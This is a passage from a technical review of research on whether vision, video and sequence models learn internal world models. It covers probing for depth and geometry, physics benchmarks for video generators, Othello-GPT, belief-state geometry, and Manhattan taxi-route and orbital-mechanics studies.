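The near-perfect depth scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and in a room, height in the picture and the type of object often show which is farther. OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, scored 99.2%, even though the dense probe had found little depth information in CLIP models. A shadow usually touches its object, so nearness may also predict many of the answers to the shadow question. The question about perpendicular planes is probably more informative, because position and category help less with it and the networks differ more on it.

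Zhan and colleagues suggest that the networks may model material and occlusion less well, or may store them in a form that a linear probe can't read. All of these scores measure only what a probe can read from the network's features. Even if a classifier can use those features to pair shadows with objects, the network itself may not relate the shadow to the light.

### Information that the answers leave out

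A linear probe can recover geometry from a model's internal representations much more accurately than the model reports it in words. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?*, trained linear probes to estimate how far each finger bends in a photograph of a hand. The best probe, on the image encoder SigLIP 2, had an average error of 6.1 degrees and explained 56% of the variance. A probe on the small chat model Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an error of 7.3 degrees. When asked for the angles in words, the same chat model was off by 39.3 degrees, or 20.0 with three worked examples in the prompt.

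The information was in the activations, but the model's written answers didn't reflect it. Light fine-tuning on 2,000 images cut the error of those answers from 20.0 to 7.5 degrees, which Shkolnikov takes as evidence that training can connect existing geometry to the text output. The drop in error exaggerates this effect, because always giving the average angles would be off by only 9 or 10 degrees, judging by the probes' errors and the variance they explain. Most of the improvement could therefore come from learning what a typical hand looks like. The tuned answers explained 30% of the variance, so the model learned more than that, but the probe on the untuned model explained 44%.

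### Comparing training objectives

These studies disagree about which kind of training produces the best geometry:

| Test | DINOv2 | CLIP or OpenCLIP | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in rooms (El Banani and colleagues), higher is better | 93.4% | 52.1% | 82.6% |
| Perpendicular planes (Zhan and colleagues), higher is better | 82.1% | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| Reconstruction error (Chen and colleagues), lower is better | 8.6 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
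| Variance in finger angles explained (Shkolnikov), higher is better | 52% | 55% | Not tested |

CLIP comes last in two of these comparisons and first in the other two. The studies used networks of different sizes and different readout methods, and the choice of readout can greatly change the result. When Shkolnikov estimated the direction of a person's head from DINOv2, a probe on the average of all patches explained 53% of the variance, while one that could learn which patches to attend to explained 89%.

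Architecture can also affect how well a network encodes depth. El Banani and colleagues found that replacing CLIP's transformer with a convolutional network, trained on the same LAION images, raised its depth score from 52.5% to 78.1%. So training on captions doesn't by itself prevent a network from encoding depth. But in Shkolnikov's tests, a transformer and a convolutional network trained on the same ImageNet labels scored similarly (38% and 41% of the variance), while five encoders with self-supervised or caption-based training all reached about 55%.

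Those five encoders matter for the claim that large models converge on one representation. Their accuracy was almost equal, but one pair scored only 0.41 on a standard measure of similarity between representations, where 1 means identical. Networks can therefore make the same variable equally readable without representing pictures in the same way. Shkolnikov adds that the number of dimensions may partly explain this, since there are many ways to read five numbers from a thousand.

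### Learning geometry from video

A video shows the same scene from many camera positions, so training on video might help where image models fail. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) froze several video models and trained a shallow transformer on their activations. From four frames of a video, it predicted each pixel's depth, the camera's movements, and each pixel's position in the first frame's coordinate system. The last task requires the scene's shape in a shared coordinate system, which depth relative to each camera doesn't provide.

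| Frozen network | Depth error, large scenes | Position error, large scenes | Position error, single objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.53 | 2.81 | 0.56 |
| V-JEPA, self-supervised on video | 0.61 | 1.58 | 0.44 |
| CogVideoX, video generator | 0.61 | 1.75 | 0.49 |
| WAN2.1-14B, video generator | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.28 |
| Fast3R, trained on 3D positions | 0.51 | 1.38 | 0.26 |

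DINOv2 was as good as V-JEPA at depth but much worse at positions in a shared coordinate frame, the same weakness seen in the matching test. WAN2.1-14B, trained without 3D labels, beat the specialist Fast3R on the large scenes. Fast3R was slightly better on the objects, which came from a dataset it had trained on. DINOv2 is a useful control because the same readout could also try to combine its separate frames. The reference values came from another network, VGGT, so the errors measure disagreement with VGGT, not with physical measurements.

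Scale had mixed effects. Increasing WAN from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters reduced its position error by 23%, while increasing CogVideoX from 2 to 5 billion raised its error by 2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training data explains the difference, since WAN's developers also added high-quality video for the larger model. They couldn't test this because they found no public models that differ only in the amount of training data.

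Better prediction doesn't guarantee better geometry either. In *Less Decoder is More Encoder*, Kaashyap, Anthony and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict a scene from a new camera position. An encoder summarised the available photographs, and a decoder used the summary to predict the frozen DINOv3 network's activations for the new view, rather than its pixels. When the researchers let the decoder combine information across a larger area of the new view, its predictions improved, but the encoder's summary became less useful for matching points and locating the camera. The decoder could fill in the view using general patterns it had learned from images, so good predictions required less information about the scene from the encoder.

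This makes a low training loss weaker evidence of a good internal model, because the loss depends on the whole network and researchers probe only one part of it. Kaashyap and colleagues got the best geometry by preventing the decoder from combining patches at all. Their training also supplies the camera's position for every picture. In causal terms, the network learns which intervention on the camera separates one view from another, and a web crawl of single photographs doesn't include that information. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports a method whose matching error stays low even at extreme viewing angles, so the dependence on viewpoint is not a fixed limit of such networks.

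### Turning a generator into a depth estimator

If a generator already represents geometry, a little extra training should be enough for it to produce depth maps. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, using Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro. They encoded depth maps, surface-normal maps and object outlines as ordinary colour pictures and added these to the generator's usual training data in a very small proportion. The depth and normal examples came from rendering software, and no training example came from the test benchmarks.

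The resulting model, Vision Banana, estimated depth in metres from a single picture. On average across four datasets, its estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for 92.9% of pixels, compared with 91.8% for the specialist Depth Anything 3. Its surface normals were off by 18.9 degrees on average, compared with 19.6 for the best specialist. It also remained about as good as the original model at generating pictures. People preferred its results to the original's in 53.5% of comparisons for new pictures and 47.8% for edits.

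A very small proportion of a huge training set can still be many images, so an absolute count is more informative. In *Video Generative Models as Geometry Learner*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the generator Stable Video Diffusion on about 59,000 synthetic examples and report that it rivals specialist models trained on over 100 times as much data.

Gabeur and colleagues see their result as strong evidence that the generator already had the necessary representations. El Banani and colleagues had avoided fine-tuning because its success can mean either that a network already represents geometry or only that its weights are a good starting point for learning it. The small amount of fine-tuning data favours the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since either way most of the learning happened in pretraining and the developers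 only had to specify which variable they wanted. But a model that can produce a depth map on request doesn't necessarily use depth when it generates other images.

### Editing depth inside a generator

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) tested directly whether an early version of Stable Diffusion, trained without depth information, uses depth internally. The model makes a picture by removing noise from a random starting point, here in 15 steps. They generated pictures from varied prompts, kept 617 of them, and estimated their depth with MiDaS. They then trained linear probes to predict that depth from the model's activations.

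By the last step, the probes' average error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for a copy of the network with random weights. The error was already 0.53 at step 5, when the unfinished picture still looked like noise to a person. A probe on the separate component that converts the generator's compressed code into pixels had an error of 0.96 at that step, so depth wasn't easily readable from the unfinished picture itself.

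For the intervention, they shifted the depth map of a 512-pixel-wide picture by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. During the first three steps of generation, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted map, then let the generator finish with the same prompt and starting noise. The depth of the new pictures moved towards the shifted map, whereas the layout would have stayed the same if the generator did not use the information the probe measured. The median error relative to the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original pictures. A similar edit to the representation of the main object moved the object, raising its median overlap with the intended position from 0.46 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1.

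This shows that the generator uses the representation the probe found, which none of the probing results show. It is weaker evidence that the generator uses depth in particular. Shifting a depth map sideways also shifts the outline of every object, so a generator that represented only outlines and positions could respond similarly. The experiment compared the edited pictures with unedited ones, but not with the results of equally large edits in other directions. MiDaS also supplied both the labels for the probe and the measurements of the result, so any cue that causes errors in its depth estimates could affect both.

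A smaller experiment came closer to testing the causal relations. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg inserted a second object into the depth representation and moved it farther away in steps. The new object receded in the resulting pictures, and in some it also blurred, as a distant object does when a camera focuses on something near. The edited depth map did not specify blur, so the generator seems to have linked depth to focus by itself. The object also shrank in one picture, but that is not independent evidence, because the researchers had already shrunk it in the map to respect perspective. They made these edits by hand and show only a few examples.

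A generator can respond to depth and still get other relations in the scene wrong. Zhan and colleagues show Stable Diffusion filling in a missing part of a photograph with a shadow that fits the direction of the light. They also cite a study in which errors in shadows and vanishing points distinguished generated pictures from real ones. Newer generators may make fewer such errors. A direct test would be to edit a generator's internal representation of the light and check whether every shadow moves to match while the objects keep their shapes.

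## Physical laws in video models

A model that accurately predicts what happens next in a video may have learned how physical causes work, or it may just continue each clip as similar training clips did. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp et al., 2025) describes the dispute. Optimists argue that a model can't keep predicting the next frame without learning that objects fall and liquids mix. Sceptics reply that a model trained only on recorded video gets no data on the effects of its own interventions, so it can hardly distinguish causes from correlates.

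Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, make the question precise. Let $z_t$ be the physical state at frame $t$, such as a ball's position and velocity. Then, approximately,

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \delta F(z_t), \qquad I_t = R(z_t),$$

where $F$ is the law of motion, $\delta$ is the time between frames, and $R$ turns the state into a picture $I_t$. A model that has learned $F$ can start from any state. A model that matches stored cases does equally well near its training data but fails further away. If every training ball moved at a speed between 1 and 4, and a new ball moves at 6, the first model keeps it at 6 and the second slows it to about 4.

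### Predicting pixels and predicting features

Developers usually train video models by hiding or corrupting part of a clip and having the network restore it. In pixel prediction, the training loss compares the network's output with the original pixels. VideoMAEv2 fills in hidden patches this way, and video generators do something similar when they remove noise from a clip, usually a compressed version of it. Because the loss includes every pixel, a fluttering leaf can affect it as much as the path of a ball.

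Meta's V-JEPA predicts abstract features instead. An encoder $f$ converts the visible part of the video, $V_{\text{seen}}$, into features, and a predictor $p$ estimates the features of the hidden part. Training minimises

$$\lVert p(f(V_{\text{seen}})) - \bar f(V_{\text{hidden}}) \rVert_1,$$

where $\bar f$ is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the encoder. (Without some such device, the encoder could bring the loss to zero by giving every video the same features.) Because the encoder also shapes the target, it can discard details that no one could predict, such as the leaf's exact movement. It might equally discard a physical cause that rarely matters in the training videos.

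### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists test what infants know about objects by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of them impossible. For instance, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or vanishes. Infants who look longer at the impossible scene presumably expected something else. When this violation-of-expectation test is applied to a video model, the model's prediction error is used as the measure of "surprise". The model passes if its error is larger for the impossible video, so random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

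*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on V-JEPA without further training. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test set, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2 and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored only slightly above untrained networks.

Accuracy varied with the type of event. These figures are for a somewhat smaller V-JEPA trained only on tutorial videos:

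| What the impossible video violates | Test set | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects continue to exist when hidden | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects move along continuous paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects need support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

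On GRASP, V-JEPA was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting violations involving collisions, solidity (objects passing through each other) or changes of colour. On InfLevel-lab, it was not significantly better at detecting violations of gravity. Garrido and colleagues suspect that this is partly because V-JEPA's frame rate is low and because contact between objects is too rare in the training videos.

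The comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of predicting features. VideoMAEv2 was trained on different data, and the language models were scored on their answers about which video was impossible, so their activations may have contained information missing from those answers. Both language models also date from 2024. For every model, the researchers chose the video context length that gave the best score on each property, so all the figures are best cases.

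The result is still good evidence that a network can learn these expectations without built-in knowledge of objects. Learning them did not take much scale, either. A model with 115 million parameters scored over 85% on IntPhys, and one trained on 128 hours of different videos scored above 70% on every property considered. The kind of video mattered more, since a model trained only on short clips of people handling objects was close to chance.

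But a model can pass the test with only coarse predictions. A model that predicted unsupported objects would fall at half the correct rate could still assign higher surprise to an object that hung in the air than to one that fell normally.

### Simulated balls outside the training range

Kang and colleagues measured predicted motion numerically. They simulated a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a curve. They trained video generators with 22 to 310 million parameters from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million videos. Each generator received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to determine the speed, and continued it.

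Within the training range, larger models trained on more data predicted motion almost perfectly. For constant motion, the error in speed fell from 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data to 0.012 for the largest with the most, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in the true videos. For balls with sizes or speeds outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427. A medium-sized model's error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358 as its data grew a hundredfold, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better.

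New combinations of familiar objects gave a more encouraging result. Each scene in this test contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 selections. The researchers withheld ten selections for testing and had people judge how many generated videos broke the laws of physics:

| Selections in training | Training videos | Physically wrong, familiar selections | Physically wrong, new selections |
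|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A smaller model trained on all 60 selections got 24% of the new ones wrong, so model size helped too. Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations rather than the number of videos. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, because both increased together. But the nearly constant results on familiar selections suggest that the smallest dataset already had enough videos of each.

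In further tests, when training left out a wide band of middle speeds, the generators made balls in that band speed up or slow down towards speeds seen in training. When the gap was narrower, they mostly handled the missing speeds correctly. For collisions, they did well on unseen pairs of speeds surrounded by pairs from training, but badly on pairs outside that region.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators copy the closest training example. In one experiment, they trained a model on fast balls moving right and tested it on slow ones, which it tended to speed up. After they added mirror-image videos to the training set, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction. Copying the example closest in velocity wouldn't produce these reversals, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to a training ball moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. "Closest"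 must therefore mean something other than closest in velocity. The reversals show that the model had not learned the law of inertia, but they are weaker evidence of what it does instead.

A model trained on videos of red balls and blue squares was given opening frames showing either a red square or a blue ball. In all 1,400 tests, it turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares. Comparing other attributes in pairs gave a consistent order of priority: colour, size, velocity, then shape. The training videos fit the correct rule, "objects keep their shape", and the incorrect rule, "red objects are balls", equally well.

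It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial generators, which are much larger and train on far more varied video. With more varied training data, many cases that would otherwise require extrapolation need only interpolation, which Kang's models did well. But training alone did not lead these models to apply the same law outside the training range, even to a ball moving at constant velocity.

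### Continuing real experiments

Motamed and colleagues tested commercial video generators on Physics-IQ, their benchmark of 66 staged experiments in mechanics, fluids, optics, heat and magnetism, each filmed twice from three angles. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a row of falling dominoes. A generator gets a written description and either the first three seconds of video or only the last frame of that clip, then produces the next five seconds. The score mainly measures whether movement occurs in the right places, at the right times and in the right amounts. A score of 100 means the generated video matches the real one as closely as a second filming does.

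VideoPoet, given several opening frames, had the highest physics score of the eight models, at 29.5. The best score from a single frame was 22.8. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos but came last with 10.0, partly because it kept cutting to new shots. Realism and physics scores had no significant correlation, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one. Some errors resembled the colour and shape confusions in Kang's simulations. For example, a generator given a red pool table immediately turned it green.

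*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sora's successor, Sora 2, scored 42.8 on the original benchmark in October 2025, nearly double the best single-frame result from January 2025. But the paper's audit shows how much the score depends on things other than physics. Of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions, and 59 contained irrelevant movement that counted towards the score. In April 2026, Sora 2 scored only 12.7 with the same prompts. Better prompts, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised this to 25.3.

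On the corrected benchmark, which uses a different scoring formula, the six models tested in spring 2026 scored between 25 and 35 with improved prompts. xAI's Grok Imagine Video scored highest at 34.8, and the October run of Sora 2 would have scored 40.6. Larger and newer generators have therefore improved on the first results, but they still score less than half of what two real recordings score when compared with each other.

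### Changing one physical cause

Google's Veo 3, which the Physics-IQ audit did not cover, can do many visual tasks from a prompt alone. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it a starting picture and an instruction, then judged 12 videos per task themselves. Veo 3 showed the correct reflections in a rolling mirrored ball in every video, and the inverted view through a glass ball in 92% of videos. Objects fell correctly in half the videos set on Earth and half of those set on the Moon. A burner had the right effect on the material above it in only 25% of videos.

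In such tests, the prompt can reveal the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall only because the prompt said so. The prompts for Veo's gravity tests said that the objects fall. The buoyancy test is more informative because its prompt said only that a hand lets go of the object. A bottle cap behaved correctly in 58% of videos and a rock in 83%, so Veo responded to the kind of object. However, a language model rewrites prompts before Veo receives them, and it could have added the outcome.

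*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing interventions. The researchers simulated 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a sliding book hitting a can, and changed gravity, friction or starting speed while keeping everything else fixed. They gave ten video generators the first frame and a prompt with the physical values, then worked out which value best explained the motion in each generated video.

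The gravity values in the prompts barely affected how objects moved in the generated videos. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between requested and measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, compared with 0.77 for videos from the simulator. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error, yet when the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², its objects moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s².

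A second measure used pairs of conditions with opposite outcomes. For example, a fast book might knock the can onto a shelf, while a slow one leaves it on the table. A model that always leaves the can on the table gets half of the single cases right but none of the pairs. PhysRVG scored 50% on single cases and 0% on pairs because its objects hardly moved. MiniMax-H3 got about 70% of single cases right near the point where the outcome changes. If its errors were independent, it would get about 49% of pairs right, but it got only 19%, which suggests that it often produced the same outcome for both conditions.

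A version of Wan 2.2 with 14 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as Kang's largest model, had the best score, getting 42% of pairs right when the prompts described the expected outcome. When the prompts left it out, no model got more than 12% right. The ten models tested did not include Veo or Sora, so the results don't show what the strongest commercial systems can do. Among the models tested, greater scale has not produced reliable responses to changes in physical causes.

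The models may fail partly because they can't connect a number in the prompt with motion, which web videos rarely teach. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a smaller Wan model on simulated videos with known values and added a component that encodes the numbers. On kinds of interaction left out of the training, the error in speed fell from 93% to 13–16%, and the error in gravity fell from 140% to 40–69%. These figures come from few videos, and the new interactions involved no new objects or ranges of values. Training on simulated interventions improved the consequences of the motion much less than the motion itself, as success on pairs rose from 0% to at most 15% with one style of prompt and hardly changed with another.

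Training on actions doesn't remove the problem of extrapolation either. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a video model that receives actions as well as images, so its training data include the effects of pushing a cube or pouring water. The model predicted well under familiar conditions but less well under new ones, especially with cloth, loose particles and machines with many joints.

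## The state of the world inside sequence models

Language models and other sequence models predict symbols, such as words or game moves, much as video models predict frames. Some system produced each sequence, and at every step that system was in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. If a network that sees only the moves comes to represent the board, it learned that representation through prediction alone.

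### Othello-GPT

The best-known test uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of other discs, which may have changed several times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of up to 60 squares in the order they were played. The network wasn't given the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02%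 when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on an untrained network, so the probe wasn't computing the board from the moves by itself.

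To find out whether the network uses this board, they edited it:

1. Take a partial game and choose a disc to change, say from white to black.
2. Partway through the network, adjust the activations until the probe reports the new colour.
3. Repeat this at every later layer, because later layers otherwise tend to restore the old colour.
4. Compare the predicted moves with the moves that are legal on the edited board.

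When scored against the edited board, the predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Othello-GPT can't have seen such boards in training, so it must apply something close to the real rules to whatever board its activations represent. This is unusually strong evidence that a network trained only on prediction can learn a causal variable, because changing the variable had the effects that the rules of the game require.

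The linear probes had failed because they looked for the wrong variables. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player, and linear probes then reached an accuracy of 99.6%. Let $m$ be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour (1 for black, −1 for white) is

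$$c = m \cdot t.$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them, so it can't recover colour from a network that stores $m$. Editing also became simpler. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The black/white code and the "mine"/"yours" code both describe the board completely once we know whose turn it is. The network probably learned "mine" and "yours" because the rule for legal moves is then the same for both players. The variables that make prediction easy may not be the ones a person would write down. A researcher who tried only linear probes for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent the board.

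The network doesn't rely only on its representation of the board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

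### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of geographic location in the Llama-2 language models. They fed in the names of almost 40,000 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes explained 91% of the variance. Probes explained 84% of the variance for the years historical figures died, but only 36% for locations within New York City.

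A probe could score well even if the model stored only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn the countries' coordinates during its own training. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole countries out of that training. The error for those countries rose from 0.07 to 0.16, where random guessing gets 0.5. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right place, and Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map. They also fixed the value of a single neuron in the smallest model, which changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, film and book. This shows that the model makes some use of dates, though they tested only a handful of examples.

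Much simpler methods produce similar maps. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers learned from the words around it. These vectors already carry information about latitude and longitude, partly because words such as "Madagascar" and "dengue" are closer to the names of southern places. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains the maps by how often place names occur together, which depends mostly on the distance between the places. It proves that word vectors trained on such data will form a map, and finds the same pattern in larger models.

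The map is more than a correlation, because distance affects which places people mention together, so the models have recovered one of the causes of the text. But it is a weak test of causal knowledge, because places don't move and a model can store their positions without representing how anything changes. Gurnee and Tegmark say that such representations are not a dynamic causal world model.

### Belief states

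The moves of an Othello game determine the board exactly. Most sequences leave the state uncertain, and the best possible predictor then keeps a probability for each state it might be in. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether networks learn it. If $\eta$ is the current belief, as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the system emits symbol $x$ and moves from state $i$ to state $j$, then seeing $x$ changes the belief to

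$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

One example is a sequence that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is one half in both cases, so a network trained to predict only the next symbol could treat them as the same. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second.

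Small transformers distinguished belief states that predict the same next symbol. On a process with 36 belief states, many of which share a next-symbol prediction, the distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched the differences in next-symbol probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). On another process, where the belief states form a fractal, a linear map of the activations reproduced the fractal, and the reproduction became sharper during training.

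Those networks had trained on nothing else. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. The researchers prompted the models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden processes, most of them designed for the study. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the belief states, depending on the model and process. When the researchers replaced the represented belief with a different one in the last third of the layers, the predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

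So ordinary pretraining can teach a model to infer the state of an unfamiliar system from the prompt alone. But predictions from the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last four or five letters, and the processes were chosen to be fairly predictable. Because next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, the edits may also have worked by changing those probabilities rather than the rest of the belief.

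Evidence from ordinary language is more limited. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a model trained on text with a planted hidden variable tracked a noisier version of the ideal belief. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for belief states whose subject was not known in advance, and found only one candidate supported by both prediction and intervention.

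### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A model can predict the next symbol well while tracking very little of the underlying state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal unless the column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

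A stricter test checks whether the model treats equivalent histories alike. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which supports the claim that Othello networks learn the board, says that a world model is ideally a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. By that standard, two routes to the same intersection in a city should leave a model in equivalent states, with the same onward routes available.

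Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, based on real taxi journeys. One training set used shortest routes, another used routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks. They tested whether the models allowed the same continuations after two routes to the same place. They also introduced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns and letting it continue.

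| | Shortest routes | Shortest with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Next turn legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same continuations from same place | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
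| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time but usually got lost after a few detours. A probe could still identify the current intersection from the model's activations, so the probe's success is weak evidence of how well the model could navigate from there.

The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted each model's routes. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one. Yet the random-walk model handled detours almost perfectly, and 97% of its routes were still valid when half the turns were replaced, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile.

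The test of equivalent routes is strict too. A model fails at a location if even one of 30 sampled continuations includes a turn to which it assigns a very low probability after the other route. If errors were independent, a model whose predictions matched on 98% of continuations would still fail about 45% of the time. But the researchers found that the number of samples made little difference, which suggests that the failures cluster at particular places.

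The same tests show that the training data also matter for Othello. The network trained on random games passed, with 98% agreement between different openings that led to the same board. A version trained on championship games had 0% agreement, and only 5% of its games remained legal when 10% of its moves were replaced.

The datasets of random games and walks were also the largest, so size may explain part of this. Dataset size can't easily explain the taxi results, because the model trained on routes with traffic had ten times as much data as the shortest-route model and did no better. A more likely reason is that random moves work like a randomised experiment. An expert's moves depend on a plan that the record leaves out, so a network can predict them from habits of play. Random moves remove those habits and reach positions that experts avoid. Web text is more like championship games, because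 people chose what to write, though it is far more varied.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts motion has learned the law behind it. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

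$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and $r$ is the distance between them.

The predicted forces were poor. The researchers also used a program to search for a formula that summarised the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula for each, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a simple model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

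That comparison is not entirely fair, because the comparison model was given the masses, and no method could learn the full force from these orbits alone. A planet's acceleration is $Gm_2/r^2$, which doesn't depend on its own mass $m_1$, so its orbit contains no information about $m_1$. But this can't explain all of the failure. When the researchers rescaled the forces in our own solar system so that each planet's mass didn't matter, the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal the masses, and again got a nonsensical formula.

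In a smaller test, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining points were also poor. All three models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the transformer received positions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, which makes distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see:

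| Past positions visible | Force explained by a linear probe | Shape of the ellipse explained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |

When the network had a long history of positions, it represented the orbit as an ellipse to be continued, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, but when it had only two positions, it represented the force, as Newton did. These results come from probing the activations without editing them, but they show that the same architecture can learn either description.

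### Why a good predictor can lack the law

The long-history network also made the better predictions. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's method predicts the next position from the last two:

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

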